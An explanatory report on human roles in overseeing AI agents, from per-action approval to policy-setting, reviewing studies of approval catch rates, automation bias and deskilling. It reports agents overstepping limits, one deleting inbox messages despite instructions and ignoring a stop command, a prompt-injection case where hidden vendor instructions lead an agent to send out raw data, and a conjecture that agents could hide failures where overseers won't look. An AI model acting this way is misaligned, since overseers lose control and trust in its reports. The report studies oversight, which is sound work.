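# Should people approve AI agents' actions in real time, or govern the agents from a distance?

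## What roles can people have when an AI agent works largely on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, files, code or payments. For example, an agent asked to pay the month's supplier bills will open the inbox, read the attachments, find the matching orders, schedule the payments and write a summary. Agents now run for hours and take thousands of actions, sometimes in groups, so nobody can examine every step. People who use them therefore have to choose their own role. They can approve actions one at a time, watch and interrupt, decide the hard cases, write the rules, or set the goals and judge the results.

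Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s, and that the big companies still define it differently. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent also cite evidence of confusion among users. In work by Shome and colleagues, some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

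### Where a person can enter

Most current agents work in a cycle. A language model plans the next step and writes a request to use a tool, such as one to send an email or run code. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, revises the plan and requests the next step, and so on until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. Only this software acts directly on outside systems, such as a bank account, so it can also hold a request until a person responds, refuse it, or log it and let it through.

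People can step in at several points. Before the run, a person can set the goal and the operating limits, meaning the enforced bounds (permissions, budgets, reachable systems) within which the agent may act without asking. Once a plan exists, a person can edit it. Before executing an action the agent requests, the software can show a permission prompt, which asks someone to allow or deny that one action. During the run, a person can follow the log and press stop, or answer when the agent refers a case to them. Afterwards, a person can audit the run, undo whatever is reversible, and tighten the limits for next time. How useful it is to step in late depends on the action, since a bad draft is easy to fix the next day but a payment to a stranger usually isn't.

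### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these roles come from control engineering. A person is *in the loop* if the agent cannot take an action until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* if the agent acts without approval while the person watches and can interrupt. People are *out of the loop* if nobody approves the action or watches in time to stop it, though someone may have written the rules beforehand and someone may read the log later.

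*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. These two categories soon proved too few for engineers working on undersea robots in the 1970s, who wanted something between steering a manipulator by hand and trusting a fully autonomous machine, which they did not know how to build. Their answer was supervisory control, in which the machine makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes over or reprograms it.

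The ten-step scale of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) has shaped the discussion ever since. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything, and the line between a person being "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls in the middle. In the commonly cited version, the computer at step five carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at step six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

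A single scale of automation misses a lot, because a machine can do one part of a job alone and another part only with permission. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system could read everything by itself but need a signature before making any payment. They also wanted designers to judge automation first by its effect on the person (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill), because it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

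Pilots' work had already shifted in this way, from handling the controls to managing the mission, with each advance in automation. Early autopilots kept the wings level, later ones held a heading and an altitude, and flight management computers then flew a route that the pilot had typed in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how similar automation across industry produced jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". By the time the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published the *Automation* chapter of its design standard in 2003, a list of levels of automation had become standard reference material.

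The question of whether a human is in the loop took on moral weight in weapons policy. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and those that fire without any human input. The organisation also counts a supervised weapon as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is too limited to matter. For example, the operator of the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to override it, according to the military analyst P. W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch. Official terms can further blur the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) points out that the 2012 US directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for both.

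DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are no longer useful. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the terms set no standard for how good the human's involvement has to be, and that they draw attention away from everything people did beforehand. His complaint applies fairly strongly to agents, whose work consists of processes nested inside other processes. A user may approve a plan and then only watch the forty steps that follow. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, reported that who these humans are and where they fit remained "very much up for grabs".

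The terms are much less ambiguous when applied to a single action. If a payment needed someone's approval before it went out, a person was in the loop for that payment, whatever was true of the rest of the task.

Human roles also differ in purpose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons policy to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. The user of an agent takes on all three roles. When users click "allow", they are supposed to catch mistakes and take responsibility for the act, and the click may later serve as training data.

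### Autonomy is a design choice

The older scales describe what the machine does, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role that remains for the user. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement. The paper illustrates the levels with an imaginary agent that has the same model and tools at each level and receives the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT.

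- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** They draft a plan together and divide the work. The user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any moment.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
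- **Level 4, approver.** The agent displays its plan for information only. It comes back when it needs a password, gets stuck, or wants a sign-off on something consequential.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user receives a finished report. Activity logs are open to inspection along the way, and the only control left is an emergency off-switch.

The same model can work at any level on that list. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs unattended all day. Better models therefore do not by themselves determine what people should do, and someone still chooses the level of autonomy, within the limits of the law. Feng and colleagues also do not treat more human involvement as always better, because a user who cannot follow complex material may introduce errors that the agent would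 have avoided alone.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may run with given tools in a given environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To assign a level, an evaluator would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human help in stages until the agent passes a threshold. The amount of help needed would determine the level. This test doesn't fit as well with the paper's own distinction between autonomy and capability, since an agent built to ask for help could score much the same as one that isn't good enough to finish alone.

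### Five roles

When an agent already works largely on its own, operators and collaborators matter less, and people who never see the live task matter more. People can have five roles. An *approver* allows or denies individual actions before they happen. A *monitor* watches a running agent and interrupts it when something looks wrong. An *escalation decision-maker* decides only the cases that the agent, or a check on it, escalates. A *policy architect* sets in advance what agents may do, must ask about and may never do. A *strategic partner* sets goals and priorities with agents, leaves the execution to them and judges the results.

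| Role | When the person acts | What the person sees | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Before each action | One proposed action, with a short description | That action, completely |
| Monitor | During the run | A stream of actions and results | Whatever has not happened yet |
| Escalation decision-maker | When a case arrives | One case and its background | The outcome of that case |
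| Policy architect | Before the run, and between runs | Past logs, incidents, test results | Every future action of a given kind |
| Strategic partner | At the start, and at reviews | Goals, plans, finished results | Direction, priorities, how much autonomy the agent keeps |

Feng and colleagues' level-4 "approver" hears from the agent only at obstacles and consequential moments, so this person is closer to an escalation decision-maker. An approver in the stricter sense answers a prompt for every action the role covers.

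Practitioners divide the roles in a similar way. A marketing-technology newsletter, chiefmartec's *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, places people in the loop, on the loop, "at the edge" for exceptions, and "before the loop", where they write both objectives and policies. Objectives and policies are worth separating because writing a policy requires knowing what can go wrong with a type of action, while judging a result requires knowing what the organisation wanted. Both are governance roles, which people carry out away from individual actions, as are auditing and granting or withdrawing autonomy.

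### One agent, seen from five chairs

Suppose a firm's agent handles supplier invoices and takes 1,000 actions a day. Most are routine, such as opening an email, reading a PDF, matching an invoice to a purchase order or filing a copy. A few move money or change where money will go. One morning an email arrives, apparently from a longtime supplier, asking the firm to use a new bank account. The request could be genuine or fraudulent.

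An *approver* gets a prompt before the agent changes the supplier's record and can refuse the change before any harm occurs. The approver gets 1,000 prompts that day, which take eight hours and twenty minutes to review at thirty seconds each.

A *monitor* can see the change only after the agent has updated the record. It appears as one line in a log that gains a new line about every half minute over an eight-hour day. If the monitor notices it, they can stop the agent before the next payment goes out.

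The *escalation decision-maker* gets only one case all morning, with the email, the old account number and the supplier's history attached, and has enough time to telephone the supplier. But the case reaches this person only if the agent or a check on it flagged the request as odd.

The *policy architect* dealt with the email months before it arrived, by writing that the agent may pay invoices that match an order, must ask before it changes bank details, and may never add a new supplier. These rules apply at any hour, but they cover only the dangers the architect thought of.

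The *strategic partner* asked the agent to pay suppliers on time and collect discounts for early payment, and reviews the figures each month. They learn of the possible fraud only when a supplier calls, still waiting for the money. They can remove the agent's access to bank details that afternoon, but the payment has already gone.

In a small firm, one accountant might hold all five roles in the same week. The firm can also choose different roles for different tasks, such as letting filing run unattended but requiring a signature for bank details.

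### The dispute

Some writers want people to supervise agents as they run. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is necessary because no test before deployment can cover every sequence of steps a flexible agent might take, and people who review only the finished output miss errors. They also argue that overseeing agents, as developers now build them, weakens the attention and skill that the job requires. Others would move people to governance. Spera (2025) describes "AI-first" systems in which agents do the operational work and humans provide supervisory, strategic or ethical guidance, and expects gains in scale and speed wherever algorithms can outperform people. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, the US Defense Department's chief AI officer, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought it was possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. A third group, which overlaps with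 the other two, would combine these roles according to risk. DiNapoli wants human control over military targeting by various means at different stages, from development to use. Mitchell and colleagues would have developers specify what an agent may do without approval, and save human attention for consequential actions. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a person who gets the prompt about the bank account actually stops the payment, which is an empirical question.

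## Do people who approve each action catch the dangerous ones?

The main argument for approving each action is that a person can stop a harmful one in time, even if nobody foresaw it. And if an approved action turns out to be a mistake, it's clear who allowed it.

An approval prompt can also hold back an agent that ignores instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Software that held each deletion until she answered would have prevented this. OpenAI reasons similarly about Codex, its programming agent. In *Running Codex safely*, the company says everyday actions should run freely and "higher-risk actions should stop for review", though it now leaves some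 of that review to software.

Some evidence suggests that supervision helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Supervisors avoided the trick more often than people working alone in ten of the sixteen tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Supervisors also almost always examined the agent's action when it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Operator itself may explain part of the improvement, since the researchers picked it as the most robust of six agents and didn't compare supervised runs with unsupervised ones. When they ran it alone, it stopped to ask in only five of the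 sixteen tasks, whereas a programming agent may ask dozens of times a day.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its programming agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking most users to approve its actions. An automated reviewer would check them instead. This is a model or program that allows, blocks or refers an agent's action in place of a human approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment on human approvers.

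Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, called auto mode, on the same commands.

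The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops) of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. With this many testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, so the gap is real for these people and these commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

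Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the software would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone would have stopped, or one extra command for every 175 dangerous ones.

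A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, and these testers mostly didn't. If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, but they refused 6. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous to everyone. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the software in place, but someone who saw fewer prompts might stay more alert. Even if testers had caught those 116 commands at their early-session rate of 17%, though, the joint figure would have reached only about 91%.

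### What approval rates can't show

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it, because most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive person would approve it too.

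Suppose a share *d* of prompts is dangerous, and a person refuses a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Their approval rate is then (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*). If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the person refuses 3% of the harmless ones, they approve 96.9% of all prompts if they refuse every dangerous one and 97.0% if they refuse none, a difference too small to distinguish the two cases by approval rate.

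*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex. In an illustrative sample from inside the company, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. That 99% approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, but boredom can't explain it because the reviewer is software. The reviewer also stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

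Users' settings are better evidence that people want to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of their coworkers let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which in effect lets it run any program it writes. One settings file always allowed a command that launches another Codex with no checks. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

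Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they are willing to say no, and it fits the idea that they read a plan more closely than a command. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their minds, preferring another design, or wanting one step done differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common answer, from 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A user might well reject a plan for using the wrong database, then accept a revised plan that finds the correct database but deletes it. Testing whether people catch more danger in plans would require repeating the swap with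 a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic published its result to defend a change to its own product, a week before the change began. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the rate at which testers refused harmless ones. The missing rate matters because if the testers were like Claude Code's users, who refuse 3% of all prompts, then refusing 5% of the dangerous commands late in a session was hardly better than refusing at random.

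The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer whose own customer database is at stake would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the commands easier to catch. On balance, the 13.6% probably underestimates how often professionals guarding their own systems would catch such commands, but nobody has measured by how much.

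It's also unclear how expert they were. The post calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart calls them "paid developers", according to the transcription by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Expertise made a large difference in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of finished code by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). An agent gave 36 people code that passed the visible checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

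Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

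Willison, who has no stake in the product, readily accepts the main conclusion. He writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

### When the danger isn't on the screen

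Approvers can catch a clearly dangerous command if they are paying attention, but many harmful actions look ordinary even to attentive approvers. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. To an approver, this would look like a routine setup step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the invoice agent. A user asks for supplier invoices to be reconciled and tells the agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine. The request is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from, which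 the usual approval prompt doesn't include.

They then tested how much the display matters. This is probably the closest independent counterpart to Anthropic's experiment. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, people stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and showing the user's original restriction plus a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. People stopped 76% when the display traced the file's history and stated the combined consequence.

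Better information clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether the consequence display improved on the log. After adjustment, people approved unsafe actions less often with the display than with the log, by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the analysis. People also took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and refused more of the legitimate requests (14% instead of 8%).

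Even the conventional prompt did over three times as well here as in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's result is higher still, with people asked to approve every action blocking 59.6% of overreach (actions that went beyond what the task authorised). But the rate varied widely between actions. Participants refused an unrequested public post about their travels 79% of the time, and an unrequested call to the airport only 12% of the time.

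These studies differ in their participants, displays and types of harm, so their catch rates aren't directly comparable. Most obviously, they differ in how often something was wrong. Half the requests were unsafe in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 7 of 18 went too far in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session. People who often see bad requests have good reason to keep reading each one. The volunteers also made only 12 or 18 decisions each, fewer than a busy developer makes in a morning. Anthropic's low figure is therefore probably more accurate for long sessions of mostly routine prompts. The higher figures are a better guide to what people can do when an agent rarely asks for approval and gives them enough information.

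Current approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, with some involving both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Reports like these can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people rarely report prompts that worked.

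Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy* and found that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, see its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. A permission prompt lets the approver control the system and intervene in time, but the approver also needs to know its abilities and limits and see what it is doing. For this reason, Passi and Singh treat oversight as a responsibility that builders and deployers share with the user.

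### How approvers describe their own habits

Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

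In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is the most encouraging finding for defenders of approval, because it suggests that people could focus on the few prompts that matter. But the finding is self-reported, and the clearly dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment should have triggered that closer look.

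Wu and colleagues found that developers who said they carefully review an agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavier use could explain some of that gap, but it remained after the study adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

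Some people presumably do approve carefully. Anthropic concedes that its automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually reviews every action with care, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But people are poor judges of whether they have been careful enough. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The invoice agent's approver has less than half a minute for each prompt.

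## Why do attention and skill decline in people who oversee agents, and can this be prevented?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. Engineers had seen similar problems in industrial plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the job as they can and leave operators the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and operators now hardly ever practise it.

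Bainbridge and later researchers describe four problems. People stop noticing rare events, accept the machine's suggestions too readily, lose track of what the system is doing, and forget how to do the work themselves. These problems need different remedies, because rest may restore attention but can't bring back a forgotten skill.

### Attention

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms should do the monitoring, although someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working.

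The limit applies most directly to someone monitoring the invoice agent by reading its log. An approver has to respond to each prompt, but can respond without paying attention. A classic way to keep plant operators alert was to make them write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are", and clicking "allow" takes even less thought.

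Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Complacency, a related problem, is the failure to check a machine that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of both and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Users of agents nearly always have competing tasks, because they delegate work so that they can do something else. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training doesn't get rid of them.

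None of these findings come from studies of people overseeing agents. An agent's log is busier and more varied than a display where almost nothing happens, so the half-hour figure may not apply. There is also little research on overseeing AI, and according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of it is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Still, the testers' falling catch rate suggests that the general pattern applies to permission prompts.

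### Losing track of the system

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing and why. Slides by SA Technologies, human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's consultancy, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and so believed the plane was descending much more slowly than it was.

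People who supervise automation are often slow to notice that it has failed and to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information. A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved.

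Awareness also takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. When an agent works for an hour and then interrupts someone, that person has had no such preparation. The delay matters less for an approver than for a pilot, because the software holds the action until the approver decides. It matters more for a monitor, who has to understand what is going wrong before the agent sends the next payment.

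Bainbridge also thought monitoring had a deeper flaw. If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Her argument applies only partly to agents, because people can still check an agent usefully where they know something it doesn't, including what they wanted from it. An agent reads invoices faster than any accountant, but the accountant may know that a particular supplier would never change banks by email.

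### Skill

Bainbridge distinguished the manual skill of controlling a process from the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Both fade without use, and people build the knowledge only by applying it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have.

The best-known recent measurement comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three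 months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the two groups consisted of different patients, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and wondered whether they had just changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in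 which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was also looking for polyps.

The study's result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using the software, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Their skill may have fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it. But busier clinics or a different mix of patients would also lower detection rates, both with and without the software, and that explanation seems at least as likely.

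A newer trial found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had such software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. A modest loss among the experienced doctors remains possible, since the 95% interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study estimated 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma. However, the software hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results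 while they used it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but over very short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. But people may give up when a tool disappears without having forgotten how to do the work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that results like these don't establish lasting skill loss, and cites a study by Karny and colleagues that detected no decline after the help ended.

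In the experiment most similar to working with agents, Shen and Tamkin found that people with AI access mastered an unfamiliar programming library less well. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that there were 52 participants, all novices. The experiment shows a failure to learn a skill, which may turn out to be a bigger problem than losing one.

Endoscopists also keep more of their job than most users of agents do. The software marks a spot on the screen, but the doctor still steers the instrument and examines the bowel. The invoice agent does nearly all of the accountant's task. Someone who hands over that much will probably lose more skill than the endoscopists did, but no one has yet measured this well over the long term.

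### Does oversight itself wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of an agent have to pursue their own goals while checking a stream of plans, tool calls and results that arrives faster than they can read it. They fall back on quick, habitual judgements, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also do less of the underlying work, so they know less when the next plan arrives and check it less thoroughly.

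They then describe a feedback loop that runs through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. An alert overseer might reject a weak plan, but a tired one approves it if the explanation sounds fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Those plans make the next overseer less careful, and the loop repeats without any developer having to intend it. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could hide its failures there.

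The evidence for the steps of this argument varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attention falls over a long session of approvals | Measured, in paid testers within one session |
| People who relied on AI do worse without it | Measured immediately afterwards; the evidence on lasting loss conflicts |
| People prefer agreeable answers | Measured, with chatbots |
| Developers reward agents for approvals by tired users | Plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues document no case |
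| Agents' plans become easier to approve and harder to check | Conjecture |
| Those plans weaken overseers further | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues seem right to call the loop "potential", because a developer can break it by rewarding something other than approval, such as whether the payment reached the right supplier. They also note a shift towards training on feedback from AI models, which they see as a further loss of human correction. But this shift would also reduce the influence of approvals from tired people.

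The slogan goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Most of the research on skill is about people who used AI to do their work, and hardly any is about people who oversaw AI while still doing the work themselves. An accountant who approves payments all morning and reconciles accounts by hand all afternoon may get tired, but is unlikely to lose accounting skills.

### Six remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and want organisations to combine several. Much of the support for these remedies comes from research on other kinds of automation, so it's largely unknown how well they work for people overseeing agents.

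An overseer can record their own view before seeing the agent's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to drift towards an answer one has already seen, and leaves a record for auditors. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people's later unaided performance was more closely associated with how much independent reasoning they had kept up than with how often they had asked a simulated assistant for help. The experiment covered only a short period, and people who reason more may simply be better at puzzles. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on people's own thinking reduced how much thinking they handed to an assistant. Recording a view first takes time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. An accountant could easily record an opinion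 first for a change of bank details, but nobody could do so for each of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily actions.

With batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. The accountant would see the day's payments in one list, where two payments to the same new account stand out. Reviewers are interrupted less and have more context, and people in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught more when they could see earlier steps. But the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also reviewed finished work, and they missed most of the silent defects. A batch can also include irreversible actions, which the software has to hold until the review is over.

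Organisations can plant errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer is still paying attention. A miss can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment used much the same method to measure attention, so planted errors can reveal lapses. It is less certain that they also keep people alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to hold operators' attention, because they would stop trusting the system. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers may use the scores to rate staff, who would then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

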